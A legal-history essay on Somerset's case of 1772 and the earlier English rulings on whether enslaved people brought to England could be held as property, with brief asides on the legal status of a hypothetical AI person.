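# Somerset's case and the free-soil principle that slavery needs positive law

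## How English law treated enslaved people before 1772

Somerset's case is the 1772 English judgment that freed James Somerset, an enslaved man whose master was about to ship him to Jamaica for sale. Lawyers have since drawn from it the principle that nobody can own a person unless some law plainly grants that power. It is one of several rulings, including others from Scotland, France, the Dutch Republic and the United States, on the free-soil principle, under which an enslaved person who enters a territory without slavery becomes free, or cannot be held as a slave while there. A similar question would arise about whether owning an AI person, meaning a hypothetical AI system with whatever properties make a being a person morally, would require an express statute or only ordinary property law. As far as anyone knows, no court has recognised such a being. English judges had dealt with the human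 version of the question for two centuries before Somerset's case, with little help from Parliament.

### The legal terms

Positive law is law laid down by a human authority, such as a statute or, on some readings, a settled custom, as opposed to principles that people reach by moral reasoning. A speed limit is positive law because moral reasoning alone can't set it at exactly thirty miles an hour. The common law is the part of English and American law that judges make by deciding cases. Murder is still a common-law crime in England because judges developed its definition and Parliament has never replaced it with a statutory one.

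Under chattel slavery, the law treats a person as movable property that an owner can sell, bequeath and punish at will. A Virginia planter of the 1750s could leave a man to his son much as he would leave a horse. Villeinage was the hereditary unfree status of medieval English law. A villein could not quit his lord's service, but he could sue a stranger who beat him, as any free man could. The status had almost died out by 1600, but nobody had formally abolished it, so lawyers for slaveholders kept invoking it.

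Trover was a lawsuit for damages against someone who wrongfully kept the claimant's goods. A master could not bring trover for a runaway apprentice, because an apprentice was not goods. A court that allowed trover for a human being had therefore accepted that the person was property. In trover one would-be owner usually sued another, and the enslaved person was not a party. Habeas corpus is a court order that makes a jailer produce a prisoner and show a lawful cause for holding him. In habeas corpus cases the dispute was between the captive and whoever held him.

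### From Cartwright's Case to Gelly v Cleve

The oldest authority is a case from about 1569, which is also the most poorly documented. A man named Cartwright had brought a slave from Russia and wanted to "scourge" (whip) him. Someone challenged this, and a court supposedly resolved that "England was too pure an Air for Slaves to breathe in". No law reporter recorded the case at the time. The words come from John Rushworth's *Historical Collections* of 1686, which repeats them at second hand in connection with John Lilburne, a radical pamphleteer who had himself been whipped. Green (2021), a legal commentator, leaves open whether any judge spoke them.

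Even the occasion of the quotation is uncertain. The encyclopaedia entry *English Common Law, Slavery and* (Kaufmann 2008) places it at Lilburne's trial before the Star Chamber in 1637. *Somerset's Case and Its Antecedents in Imperial Perspective* (Van Cleve 2006) dates it to 1645, when Lilburne's counsel argued that the whipping had been unlawfully severe. On either date, the dispute was about how hard one person may whip another, and Van Cleve found no English slavery case before Somerset's that relied on the quotation. It is therefore weak evidence that Tudor law freed anyone.

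In 1587 Hector Nuñez complained to the Court of Requests that he had no remedy at common law to compel lifelong service from an "Ethiopian" who refused to serve him. This is stronger evidence, but it should also be read with caution, since litigants in that kind of court had to plead that the ordinary courts could not help them.

The first slavery case with a proper report was Butts v Penny (1677). Thomas Butts, who had worked for the Royal African Company, a slave-trading monopoly under royal patronage, brought trover in the King's Bench against a Barbados planter for taking enslaved people from him. Law reports were then private notes, and the two for this case, both printed in Brewer's *Slavery in the courts*, differ on basic facts. Creswell Levinz, later a judge, recorded a claim for 100 people. Joseph Keble, a non-practising barrister who took notes in court every day, recorded ten and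 a half, the half apparently being Butts's share in a person he owned jointly.

Penny's counsel argued that nobody could have enough property in a man's person to support trover, and that even a lord held his villeins only by compact or conquest. The court disagreed because merchants customarily bought and sold such people as merchandise and because the captives were infidels, meaning non-Christians. The jury had found both as facts, and neither reporter mentions a statute. Judgment for Butts was only provisional. The Attorney General asked to be heard, and the court put the matter off and never entered a final judgment. Neither reporter places the captives in England. The sales that the jury described took place in America according to Levinz and in India according to Keble, so the case is better authority for a trade in people overseas than for holding them in London.

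Keble also reported, as Levinz did not, that the captives counted as goods only until they converted to Christianity, which freed them. A property right that captives could end by being baptised was a poor basis for a plantation economy, and owners worried about baptism for the next half-century.

Other courts still reached the same result. Lowe v Elton, also of 1677, did so on the same religious ground. In Gelly v Cleve (1694) the Court of Common Pleas allowed trover for a Black boy because "they are heathens, and therefore a man may have property in them". The judges added that they would take notice of the heathenism even if no one pleaded it. This decision too is known at second hand, from a few lines that a Mr Place supplied for the report of a later case. The University of Maryland's *Rewriting slave law* reproduces those lines.

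### Chief Justice Holt, 1696 to 1706

That later case was Chamberlain v Harvey (1696–97), before Sir John Holt, appointed chief justice of the King's Bench after the revolution that removed James II. It concerned a man, unnamed in the printed reports, who was born to enslaved parents on a Barbados plantation. A Barbados act of 1668 made enslaved people real estate, so they passed to heirs like land. When the planter died, his widow received a third of the estate for her lifetime, including this man, and his son, Willoughby Chamberlain, was to inherit that share after her. Her second husband took the man to England in about 1684. A clergyman there baptised the man without Chamberlain's knowledge, the husband later turned him out, and by 1695 he was working for Robert Harvey at six pounds a year. Chamberlain sued Harvey in trespass for carrying off property worth £100.

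His counsel argued from the law of villeinage that only a lord's own act could free a villein, and added that if baptism freed slaves, few would remain slaves. Harvey's counsel replied that slavery was against the law of nature. He allowed that a man might lose his liberty by a particular law of his country, by capture in war or by selling himself for his keep, but said that the jury had found none of these. He argued that the Barbados act was law only for Barbados and stopped applying to the man once he left. He added that even the King could not send a subject abroad against his will. Somerset's lawyers would repeat much of this argument in 1772.

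Holt's court found for Harvey, but on narrower ground. It held that a master could not sue for the taking of the man as a chattel, because he was "no other than a slavish servant". A master could sue only for the loss of his servant's work, not for the man's price or for injuries to him. The judges gave no opinion on baptism. They also did not declare the man free, and the remedy they left open makes sense only if he still had some duty to serve after the voyage.

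In Smith v Browne and Cooper, which most lists date to 1701, a seller sued for the price of a man whom he claimed to have sold in England. Holt refused the claim with the remark that has followed him ever since: as soon as a Black man comes into England he becomes free, and "one may be a villein in England, but not a slave". He then told the plaintiff how to win. He should have pleaded that the sale took place in Virginia, where the royal prerogative and not the common law governed. This was a fiction, and everybody in court would have known it. It kept the doctrine clean and let the seller have his money. (The Attorney General intervened here as well, on the ground that slaves in Virginia were real estate and passed only by deed, and the court gave no judgment.)

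Smith v Gould (1706) shows the same mixture. The court again refused trover and rejected Butts v Penny outright, reasoning that the common law knew no difference between Black people and others and that no man could have property in another. But it allowed the plaintiff to sue in trespass for the taking of his captive, and to prove in that suit that he had bought the man. Justice Powell observed that a man might sell his captive, who would then be the buyer's captive. As Van Cleve points out, Gould gave owners a far stronger claim than Chamberlain had. Nor did Holt oppose the slave trade. In 1689 he and nine other judges had formally advised the Crown that Black people were merchandise under the Navigation Acts, which reserved colonial commerce for English ships.

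### From the Yorke-Talbot opinion to Stapylton

Holt's rulings and the belief that baptism freed slaves worried people with money in the plantations. In January 1729 the Crown's two senior lawyers, Attorney General Philip Yorke and Solicitor General Charles Talbot, signed a short opinion. They wrote that a slave who came from the West Indies to Great Britain or Ireland, with or without his master, did not become free. In their view he remained his master's property, baptism did not change his status, and his master could legally compel him to return to the plantations.

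Yorke and Talbot cited no authority and gave no reasons in their opinion. Leah (2021), in *Confronting the Yorke-Talbot Slavery Opinion and its legacy within English law*, traces its first printing to a notice in the *Boston Gazette* of 7 September 1730, which suggests that colonial slave owners wanted the reassurance. Mansfield later reportedly dismissed the opinion as something the two men gave after dinner in Lincoln's Inn Hall, but Leah found no contemporary source to confirm the dinner. Historians disagree about whether merchants requested the opinion, as the traditional account holds, or Christians who wanted planters to stop obstructing baptisms. It was legal advice from two eminent counsel and bound no judge, but slave owners relied on it for forty years.

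Yorke had the chance to turn his advice into a ruling in 1749, when he heard Pearne v Lisle as Lord Chancellor Hardwicke. Pearne claimed an interest in fourteen enslaved people in Antigua and wanted to stop Lisle, an Antigua resident, from leaving England before the dispute was settled. Hardwicke let Lisle go because he thought the Antigua courts could give full relief. To show this, he argued that trover lay for a slave in England and that the colonies were subject to English law, so the law was the same in both places. He reasoned that Holt must have been wrong, because if English soil freed slaves, English law would free every slave in the empire. He added that slavery was no different from villeinage, which was still lawful.

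The argument depends on there being one law for the whole empire. Holt had avoided this difficulty by treating colonial law as separate, which let England refuse slavery at home while its merchants profited from it abroad. Kaufmann underrates Pearne as a precedent, discounting it because no report was published until 1790. Mansfield, whom Hardwicke had mentored, knew the decision and described it from the bench. Famous Trials' *The Sommersett Case* has him giving its exact date, 19 October 1749, and the point about trover.

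Other judges followed Holt's position. Baron Thompson did so in Galway v Cadee in 1750, and Lord Chancellor Northington did so in Shanley v Harvey, which most sources date to 1762 and some to 1763. Shanley had brought Harvey to England as an enslaved child and given him to a niece. About an hour before she died, the niece handed Harvey some £800 and told him to make good use of it. Shanley, as administrator of her estate, sued to recover the money. Northington dismissed the claim with costs and declared that a man became free as soon as he set foot on English ground, could sue his master for ill usage, and could have habeas corpus if anyone confined him. This is the clearest statement of the free-soil principle in the English cases before Somerset's, but it did not bind later courts because it was not needed to decide a dispute about a deathbed gift.

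In R v Stapylton (1771), a master's power over a particular person was finally at issue. Robert Stapylton had tried to have Thomas Lewis, an African whom he claimed as his slave, carried out of the country by force. The campaigner Granville Sharp had him indicted for assault and false imprisonment, and Stapylton argued that a man commits no crime by moving his own property. Mansfield told the jury to presume Lewis free unless Stapylton proved otherwise. If they found that Stapylton owned Lewis, they should say so in a special verdict, which states the facts and leaves the legal question to the judges. Otherwise they should convict. They convicted, but Mansfield declined to impose any punishment.

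Mansfield's handling of the trial was ambiguous. Van Cleve notes that a judge who thought English soil freed slaves could have excluded the evidence of title, but Mansfield admitted it. He also mentioned that he had granted several writs of habeas corpus to deliver Black people to their masters, a startling use of a remedy for unlawful imprisonment. Yet he said that whether such property existed in England had "never been solemnly determined", by which he probably meant a decision of the Twelve Judges, the judges of the three main royal courts sitting together. He told Lewis's counsel that he would rather leave it undetermined, for fear of what masters stood to lose.

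### Near slavery

In 1934 Edward Fiddes thought the cases hopelessly at odds, and later historians said much the same. Van Cleve argues that the confusion comes from asking whether slavery was "legal" in England, as though the word had one meaning. He asks instead what servitude a master could enforce there, which country's law fixed a newcomer's status, and whether the end of slavery meant full freedom. On his reading, most of the legal authorities agree that English law determined a newcomer's status, whatever it had been in Barbados or Virginia, and that he could not be held as a chattel slave but was not fully free.

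He calls what remained "near slavery", meaning forced, unpaid service that lasted indefinitely and could be transferred between masters. It differed from colonial slavery chiefly in how much violence the law allowed. A master in England could beat and confine a servant but could not maim or kill him with impunity. It is unclear whether children inherited the status. The practice is well documented. An advertisement in the *London Gazette* of March 1685 sought the return of a "black boy" in a silver collar engraved with his owner's arms, and eleven people were sold in Liverpool in 1766. Estimates of the Black population of England in 1772 run from three thousand to fifteen thousand, but the share held in this condition is unknown.

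Van Cleve's account fits Holt's decisions well, because it explains how he could say that a man became free on arrival and still let the master sue for losing him. It fits the eighteenth century less well, because Van Cleve has to class the Yorke-Talbot opinion, Pearne v Lisle and Shanley v Harvey as exceptions, and the first two were the ones slaveholders relied on. In the 1760s, a master named David Lisle sued Sharp over Jonathan Strong, whom Lisle had beaten nearly to death and Sharp had nursed back to health. Sharp's own counsel believed that Sharp had no defence. So did William Blackstone, the leading legal writer of the day, although his *Commentaries* had at first declared that slaves became free on arrival.

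Brewer (2021), in *Creating a Common Law of Slavery for England and its New World Empire*, goes further and argues that real slavery, not merely a slavish servitude, was lawful in England. In her account, Parliament failed to pass an imperial slave code after the Royal African Company went bankrupt, so Charles II turned to judges who held office at his pleasure. Butts v Penny was the first result, and after the revolution Holt's court tried to undo those rulings. She may well be right about the politics, but Keble's note that baptism ended ownership counts against her claim that the rulings allowed it to be perpetual and hereditary. The disagreement affects how much Mansfield changed in 1772. On Brewer's view he was trying to overturn an existing common law of slavery, while on Van Cleve's the earlier cases had made a refusal of chattel slavery predictable.

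Both historians accept that no statute had settled the matter for England. Parliament exempted enslaved people from an import duty on goods in 1698, and in 1732 it let creditors treat those in the colonies as property for the recovery of debts. Neither act defined the status of enslaved people in England. The Vagrancy Act of 1547 had made slavery a punishment for vagrants, but Parliament passed no such act for Africans. The judges who allowed trover in 1677 and 1694, and Hardwicke in 1749, relied on merchants' custom, the captives' religion and the analogy with villeins to treat people as property.

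## Somerset v Stewart and what Lord Mansfield said

On 28 November 1771 Lord Mansfield refused, with some irritation, a renewed request for judgment against Robert Stapylton. Later that day he issued a writ of habeas corpus for James Somerset, another African whose master was trying to ship him out of the country. This time the master would not settle, and there was no jury to decide the case for the judges.

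### From Virginia to the Ann and Mary

Slave traders brought James Somerset from Africa to America in 1749, and Charles Steuart, a Scottish merchant and slave trader in Norfolk, Virginia, later bought him. (Steuart's name is usually spelled Stewart in the case title.) Accounts differ on where the sale took place. Some say Jamaica or Boston, but Van Cleve, relying on recent biographical research, says Virginia. Steuart became a senior customs official after 1765. In 1769 he took Somerset to England, where Somerset served him for two years, then left and refused to come back. Steuart had him caught and put in irons on the Ann and Mary, a ship in the Thames under Captain John Knowles, and decided to sell him in Jamaica.

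Allies of Granville Sharp applied for the writ, which Mansfield addressed to Knowles. The captain's written answer, called the return, survives in the national archives. Mansfield recited it when he gave judgment, and Capel Lofft, a barrister who took notes of the case, printed the recital in his report, *Somerset v. Stewart* (1772). Knowles stated that there were many slaves in Africa, and that the laws of Virginia and Jamaica authorised the trade in them and treated them as goods. He said that Steuart had bought Somerset and never freed him, and that Steuart had come to England on business, meaning to return and take Somerset back with him. According to Knowles, Somerset had left Steuart's service without consent, so Steuart had put him on the ship for safe keeping until it sailed for Jamaica, where he would be sold.

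Courts at that time generally had to accept the facts in a return as true. Somerset's lawyers therefore could not argue, as Thomas Lewis's had against Stapylton, that the supposed owner had no title. The judges had to assume that Steuart owned Somerset under colonial law and decide whether that justified holding him by force on the Thames. Steuart claimed no contract of service and relied wholly on his right to Somerset as a slave.

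Both sides treated it as a test case. West Indian planters and merchants paid for and directed the defence, while Somerset's lawyers worked without pay. At least thirteen British newspapers covered the hearings or the decision, as did twenty-two of the twenty-four colonial papers that one researcher sampled.

### The arguments for Somerset

Five barristers spoke for Somerset in hearings from February to May 1772. Serjeant William Davy (a serjeant was a senior barrister) opened by claiming that English soil and air freed any slave who arrived, and he cited Cartwright's Case for it. He also had a better argument, based on Virginia law, which allowed Steuart to beat Somerset to death, or to cut off part of his foot for trying to escape. Both would be crimes in England, so Davy argued that an English court had to disregard the status that permitted them. He asked whether the court would let a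 Turk bring Circassian slaves to England and rape them with impunity. The argument shows that a court could not recognise all of colonial slavery, but it leaves open whether a court could recognise some milder part of it, and the defence went on to ask for that.

Davy conceded that Somerset's baptism in England had not freed him, abandoning an old claim. He also warned Mansfield that the Court of Common Pleas, a rival court that could hear the same kind of case, would never accept villeinage as a basis for slavery.

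Serjeant John Glynn, a radical Member of Parliament, said that he trusted the court to ignore the convenience of the slave colonies. He argued that the law had so disfavoured villeinage that any other kind of slavery would need a statute. James Mansfield, who was no relation of the judge, argued from natural rights and also concluded that only "the legislature" could impose slavery in England. Henry Marchant, an American lawyer who heard Davy and Glynn, wrote in his diary that the talk of British air was a "plausible Pretence" to cheat an honest American of his slave. He thought so because he saw no difference in principle between profiting from the slave trade and using slaves in a business.

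Francis Hargrave, a junior barrister who volunteered his services, made the most careful argument. He set aside the legality of slavery in the colonies and asked what could support it in England. Writers on natural law had defended slavery mainly as a consequence of capture in war or of contract. Hargrave answered that Montesquieu allowed captors to enslave only for self-preservation, and then only for a time. A contract of slavery, he said, gives the slave nothing adequate in return and cannot bind his children. He argued that English law had known only villeinage, and that a claimant had to show that a villein's condition went back beyond memory in England, which nobody could show for an African. If the law had ever admitted a second kind of slavery, it would have supplied remedies for it. He therefore considered "the silence of the laws" strong evidence against Steuart, and concluded that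 nobody could establish slavery in England until Parliament intervened.

The last of the five, a young man named Alleyne, drew the distinction that most interested the bench. He said that some legal relations are natural and hold everywhere, but that slavery is "a municipal relation", meaning one that depends on the domestic law of a particular place, and ends when the parties enter a country without that law. Mansfield approved the distinction, noting that a proper marriage is valid everywhere, while a father's powers over his children vary from country to country.

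### The arguments for Steuart

James Wallace spoke first for the other side. He pointed out that slavery existed in Asia, Africa, America and parts of Europe. Merchants could buy slaves in the West Indies, he said, "not because of positive law, but there being no law against it". England might not expressly permit slavery, but nobody had shown him an English law that forbade it. Hargrave had also argued from the law's silence, but he assumed that a person is free until some law provides otherwise. Wallace assumed that an owner keeps what he has until some law takes it from him. Almost everything in the case depends on which assumption a judge accepts.

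Wallace also relied on the Yorke-Talbot opinion, on the two decisions of 1677 and later that allowed trover, and on the acts by which Parliament had made colonial property liable for debts and transferred slaves from one trading company to another. He asked what would happen to owners in Virginia if a slave became free merely by crossing into a neighbouring country without slavery.

John Dunning, whom many regarded as the best lawyer of the day, had appeared for Lewis against Stapylton the year before. Now arguing for Steuart, he stressed that he was not defending slavery. He said he would decline to argue the case if it meant that a master could kill Somerset, eat him, or sell him and his descendants. He claimed only that Somerset owed Steuart lifelong service, subject to a ban on cruelty, and that Steuart could enforce that service without first going to court.

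Dunning supported this with English examples. Parishes bound poor children as apprentices without their consent, magistrates could compel idle people to work, and the law kept soldiers in the army after their first year whether or not they had agreed to stay. None of these people served under a freely made contract, so he argued that the lack of one could not defeat Steuart's claim. In his view, the court should class Somerset with the English servants he most resembled and enforce his service to the same extent as theirs. Dunning added that although no villeins remained, the law of villeinage was still in force and would apply to anyone who came within it.

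Davy replied that Parliament had created each of Dunning's examples by a special English statute, and that if France had made the same arrangements, they would have bound nobody in England. He also mocked the idea that English air could turn a slave into a servant and leave the "pestilent disease" to return the moment the man sailed. Yet he told the court that foreign inhabitants burdened an island's food supply, and he called a growing number of them "a nation of enemies in the heart of a State".

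Van Cleve reads Dunning's speech as a message from the planters, who cared less about losing Somerset than about the grounds on which they lost him. Dunning spoke at length about the number and value of slaves in Jamaica and the danger of revolt there, which mattered to a case about the law of England only if the decision might spread there. He also said that as many slaves would come to England whichever way the court ruled. A newspaper of 28 May supports this reading, with a report that West Indians had made Steuart promise not to settle, because nobody would invest in slaves while their legal standing was in doubt. Still, a lawyer with a weak case might talk about money and rebellion just to frighten the judges.

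### The £700,000 and the attempt to settle

Dunning estimated that there were about 14,000 slaves in England and put the price of each at £50. Mansfield did the sum from the bench:

14,000 people × £50 = £700,000

Mansfield spoke of 14,000 or 15,000 people and a loss "above" £700,000. At £50 each, 15,000 people come to £750,000, which Van Cleve, writing in 2006, converts to roughly £50 million in modern money. The figure is rough. The £50 was a colonial price, and the lowest modern estimate of England's whole Black population, 3,000, would give only £150,000, even though not all of those people were in servitude. When Mansfield raised the number of slaves in English ports, someone in court remarked that a whole fleet would not usually have six slaves aboard. The calculation also counts freedom as a total loss to the masters, though some of those freed might have stayed on for wages. At the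 same £50 each, the 166,914 slaves Dunning counted in Jamaica come to over £8.3 million, which shows why the planters had more at stake in the court's reasons than in the result.

Mansfield listed other consequences that troubled him. Freed people might claim back wages and poor relief, or sue their masters for any slight past coercion. But if the court adopted colonial slavery, it would have to accept things that English law did not tolerate. According to notes by Justice Ashhurst, one of the judges, these included a master's power to kill slaves and to hold their children. Mansfield also said that a contract to sell a slave was valid in England and that a court would enforce the price. But he thought it made a great difference that the object of the inquiry in this case was "the person of the slave himself".

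Mansfield clearly hoped to avoid a decision. He said that five or six similar cases had ended in agreement, and that Steuart could end this one by freeing Somerset. He advised merchants who thought the question commercially important to apply to Parliament, which he called the best and perhaps the only way to settle it for the future. If the parties insisted on a judgment, he would give one, and he quoted the maxim *fiat justitia, ruat caelum* (let justice be done though the heavens fall).

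Steuart did not free Somerset, and the slaveholders' appeal to Parliament failed. On 25 May 1772 their supporters brought a motion in the House of Commons, which the House disposed of by a procedural device that it often used to avoid awkward subjects. The reason is unknown, but Van Cleve suggests that Members were already divided about slavery and that ministers saw no advantage in a debate. The owners may not have tried very hard, because one newspaper reported that they were certain of winning if the case went before the Twelve Judges. They had some reason to expect that it would, since the *London Evening Post* reported Mansfield as saying that the case required such a consultation even if his own colleagues agreed. In *Somerset v. Stewart*, however, he says that there seemed to be no need for one if they agreed.

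### The judgment step by step

Mansfield gave judgment on 22 June 1772, in about two hundred words by Van Cleve's count. Some newspapers said that he had written it out, but no manuscript has turned up. The two best-known versions, Lofft's and a longer newspaper text, share the same line of reasoning:

1. Knowles has stated why he held Somerset, and the only question is whether that reason is sufficient in law. If it is, Somerset must go back. If it is not, the court must free him.
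2. The judges of the King's Bench agree on the answer, so they need not put the case before the Twelve Judges.
3. The stated reason is that Somerset left his master's service and refused to return, and that his master then held him by force in order to sell him abroad.
4. A master who exercises so great a power over someone needs authority from the law of the country where he exercises it. Steuart did so in England.
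5. A master's power differs greatly from one country to another, so Steuart's power in Virginia does not settle what he may do in England.
6. Slavery cannot rest on moral or political reasoning. Only positive law can create it.
7. The law of England does not allow or approve the power that Steuart claims.
8. Somerset must therefore go free.

The fourth step rules out reliance on Virginia law, but Dunning had asked the court to find a suitable form of servitude within English law by comparing Somerset with apprentices and soldiers. The sixth step answers him by preventing judges from establishing slavery by analogy. It also answers Wallace, because a master must now point to a law that grants the power, and the absence of a prohibition is not enough.

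Mansfield mentioned the Yorke-Talbot opinion and Hardwicke's 1749 repetition of it with respect, but decided against them without explaining where they went wrong. He did not adopt the argument that English soil frees slaves, or cite Lord Northington, who had said the same ten years earlier. He also did not say what legal status Somerset, or anyone else in his position, now had.

### Lofft's text and the newspaper text

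Within days of the judgment, several newspapers carried a fuller version. Samuel Estwick later reprinted it in *Considerations on the Negroe Cause Commonly So Called* as the most authentic copy he could find. Estwick was the London agent for Barbados and thought the decision wrong, so he had no reason to improve the text. The two versions differ on how much Mansfield decided.

| Point | Lofft's report | Newspaper text |
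|---|---|---|
| How slavery can begin | It is "incapable of being introduced on any reasons, moral or political" | It is "incapable of being now introduced by Courts of Justice upon mere reasoning" |
| Old custom | Positive law keeps its force after people have forgotten its origin | "Immemorial usage preserves the memory of positive law" after its origin is lost |
| Why odiousness matters | Nothing but positive law can support a thing so odious | Judges must take so odious a matter strictly |
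| What English law lacks | Mansfield cannot say that "this case" has the approval of English law | No master could ever "take a slave by force to be sold abroad" |

Lofft's first sentence is a general statement that no one's reasoning could justify slavery as a legal institution. The newspaper sentence concerns what judges may do at the present day. A slaveholder could accept it and still argue that slavery had entered English law long ago by some route other than positive law. Mansfield's next clause contradicts that argument, because it says that slavery cannot be traced to any other source in any country or age. The newspaper version is more useful to a court faced with a new kind of claim to own a person, because it expressly denies judges the power to extend slavery by inference. Lofft's version only implies this limit.

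Custom mattered to slaveholders because they had no English statute in their favour but did have about a century of practice. Lofft's wording keeps a forgotten law in force but doesn't explain how to prove that the law once existed. In the newspaper wording, a custom older than memory can prove it. The practice of keeping Black servants in silver collars was far too recent, and Estwick himself conceded that slavery of this kind had arisen "within, and not beyond, the memory of man". The slaveholders' claim therefore failed under either wording.

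The difference in the last row of the table explains much of the later argument about the scope of the case. A reader of Lofft can take "this case" to mean slavery itself, so that anyone who reached England was free. In the newspaper text, the final point concerns forcible removal for sale, so a master might still be entitled to unpaid service while both remained in England. But Lofft also has Mansfield say that Steuart was holding Somerset for sale abroad, so his text allows the narrow reading too, and Mansfield himself took that reading in 1785.

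Lawyers used Lofft's "so odious" sentence as the basis for the rule that courts enforce ownership of a person only where a law plainly grants it. The newspaper text supports the same rule in less memorable words, by requiring strict proof of any custom.

Historians disagree about which text to trust. Several in the twentieth century suspected Lofft of inflating Mansfield's words to suit his own opposition to slavery. Lincoln's Inn, the barristers' society Lofft joined in 1770, rejects the charge on its archive site, saying that comparison with manuscripts and newspapers shows no embellishment in the operative part of the judgment. That clears Lofft of the worst accusation but does not fully resolve the dispute, because the versions agree on the outcome and the disputed words are in the reasons.

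James Oldham, who studied Mansfield's trial notebooks, compared five versions of the judgment and preferred a manuscript that the barrister George Hill copied from the notes of John Balguy, a junior barrister. In that version, as in Lofft's, Mansfield says that slavery can never rest on natural or political principles, and the phrase about courts of justice is missing. Van Cleve prefers the newspaper text, which appeared at once, while Hill probably made his copy in 1774 or later. Mansfield could have had an inaccurate report corrected, and somebody would probably have attacked one in the pamphlet war that followed. Ashhurst's notes support the newspaper text at several points, and Estwick still relied on it in his second edition of 1773, when opponents would have been glad to point out an error.

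Van Cleve has the stronger argument on the text as a whole, because an early report that both sides accepted is hard to outweigh. The evidence is more evenly balanced on the words "by Courts of Justice". The newspapers all printed the same text, so they count as one source, while Lofft and Balguy count as two if they took their notes independently. Van Cleve's best reply is a 1767 speech in which Mansfield made a very similar argument about the limits of what judges could do.

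### Estwick's reply

Estwick had meant to publish before the judgment but missed the date. He was puzzled that Mansfield had cited Yorke and Talbot with approval and then decided the other way. He argued that Steuart lost because of a mistake in the return. Steuart had claimed Somerset as a slave, but England had no law of slavery in use. If he had claimed Somerset simply as his commercial property, Estwick thought, the Yorke-Talbot opinion would have governed and Steuart would have won.

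Estwick develops this idea in the rest of the pamphlet. He agreed with Hargrave that the common law did not recognize Black slavery and that Parliament had never enacted it for England. He therefore proposed to drop the word slavery, which he called odious, and to talk about trade instead. Parliament had declared in 1750 that the African trade was necessary to supply the colonies with enslaved people, and Estwick argued that whatever people may lawfully trade in must be property. In 1752 Parliament transferred the Royal African Company's charter, forts, "canoe-men" and "castle-slaves" (the people who worked the company's boats and forts in Africa) to a new company of merchants. An act of 1765 transferred some of these people to the Crown, which, Estwick pointed out, made the King himself a slave owner by act of Parliament.

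He then had to show that this property remained property in England. He asked for any statute that named the climates in which a person could be property and those in which he could not. Finding none, he concluded that property, once lawfully created, lasts until an equal authority ends it. He thought it obvious that if a fleet carrying 20,000 captives to America were wrecked on the English coast, its owners would not lose a million pounds because the captives had reached the shore. He also relied on an act of William III that made colonial laws void if they conflicted with English law. Since nobody treated the colonial laws that made Black people property as void, he argued, English law must accept such property too.

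Estwick quotes the 1732 act at length without noticing how well it answers his question about climates. Parliament made "Houses, Lands, Negroes" and other real estate liable for their owner's debts only if they were within the plantations, and it provided the remedies in the plantation courts. The statute therefore made people property only in the plantations. The 1752 act was similarly limited to a particular company's forts on the African coast and the people attached to them. Neither act concerned a man whom Steuart bought privately in Virginia and then brought to London.

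The 1698 act on the African trade would have served Steuart's case better. By Van Cleve's account, Parliament there exempted enslaved people, and nothing else, from duties on "all Goods and Merchandize" coming into England or the colonies. The exemption makes sense only if they would otherwise have counted as goods, and it expressly covers England. This was the closest Parliament came to treating a person who landed in England as property. But it was a tax provision, which determined what an importer owed the Crown and gave him no power to chain anyone up afterwards. It does not satisfy the express-authority rule, which requires a plain grant, because it supports ownership only by implication.

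Estwick's other difficulty is that calling Somerset property in the return would not have changed what Steuart wanted to do, which was to hold him on a ship by force and sell him. Steuart would still have needed English authority for the force, so Mansfield's fourth step would still have applied. The owner of an AI person would probably adopt Estwick's strategy, though. Without needing to ask any court to recognise slavery, he would say that he had bought a machine and the software on it, and that the law of property already protected him.

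### Why Mansfield chose positive law

Mansfield based his decision on the principle that slavery in any country needs positive law, though he could have freed Somerset by holding that the common law of England forbade chattel slavery. Van Cleve argues that the broader ground was new and unnecessary, and that Mansfield knew it would hurt colonial slaveholders.

No earlier English judgment had treated slavery as depending on positive law. Judges had argued about common-law matters such as trover, villeinage and the customs of merchants. The idea came from Somerset's lawyers, but Mansfield had already used similar reasoning about religious persecution in Harrison v Evans (1767). The City of London had fined Protestant Dissenters for refusing to serve as sheriff, although a statute barred them from the post. Mansfield told the House of Lords that persecution for conscience could not come from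 reason or the fitness of things and "can only stand upon positive law". His words in 1772 are so similar that he probably meant them. The argument was not wholly new in court, however, since Harvey's counsel had made a similar one before Holt in Chamberlain v Harvey.

The positive-law rule was partly necessary to the decision. Mansfield needed some reason to reject Dunning's request to build a new kind of servitude out of old analogies, and the rule supplied one for England. He did not need to add that it held in every country and age. Van Cleve explains the addition by the dilemma that Hardwicke had created in Pearne v Lisle. If Mansfield said that the common law forbade slavery, and the colonies lived under the same common law, he might have outlawed slavery in Jamaica. If he said that the colonies lived under a separate law, he would have taken Blackstone's side in the dispute over colonial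 rights that soon led to the American Revolution. By saying that slavery depended everywhere on positive law, he could refuse it in England, leave it in place in Jamaica and avoid ruling on how the two legal systems were related.

In Van Cleve's account, the judgment harmed slaveholders in several ways. Their property now existed only where some law supported it and only as far as that law went, which gave slaves a reason to flee across borders. Parliament had a clear path to regulating or abolishing colonial slavery, because one legislature could undo what another had made. Compensation became doubtful. Slavery also lost the support of the common law, which many people at the time believed to contain religion and morality. Van Cleve calls the judgment a "poisoned chalice" because it protected colonial slavery for the moment but weakened it for the future.

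Van Cleve also thinks Mansfield was deliberately silent about the status of people like Somerset. In his view, they remained in "near slavery", except that nobody could now remove them by force. Abolitionists could celebrate, while planters could say little had changed. He sees one real advance for everyone in England, since access to the courts and protection from unlimited violence no longer depended on birth, race or free status.

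The evidence that Mansfield intended all this is circumstantial. He was a skilled politician and had told the parties in Stapylton that he preferred the question undecided, so a calculated silence is plausible. But judges often decide no more than they must, so the brevity of his judgment is weak evidence of a plan. The historian William Wiecek, in *The Sources of Antislavery Constitutionalism in America* (1977), thought that the case governed American thinking about slavery and law for decades but that Mansfield had brought this about "unwittingly". He and Van Cleve disagree more about Mansfield's foresight than about the effects of his words. David Brion Davis doubted even the effects within the empire, and concluded that English courts had endorsed no principle that undermined colonial slave law. Van Cleve accepts this as technically accurate, because Mansfield had chosen a ground that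 kept English law separate from colonial slave law, but thinks it overlooks the damage to slavery's legal standing.

The best support for Van Cleve is the slaveholders' reaction. Edward Long, a leading defender of the planters, published an attack on the judgment the same year, and Estwick followed with a theory that would have put the right to own people back into the general law of England. When the Jamaican Assembly protested against British slave-trade legislation in 1789, its wording showed that it knew compensation was uncertain. But this was seventeen years after the judgment, and the protest does not prove that Mansfield caused the doubt.

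## Later British rulings that tested the scope of Somerset

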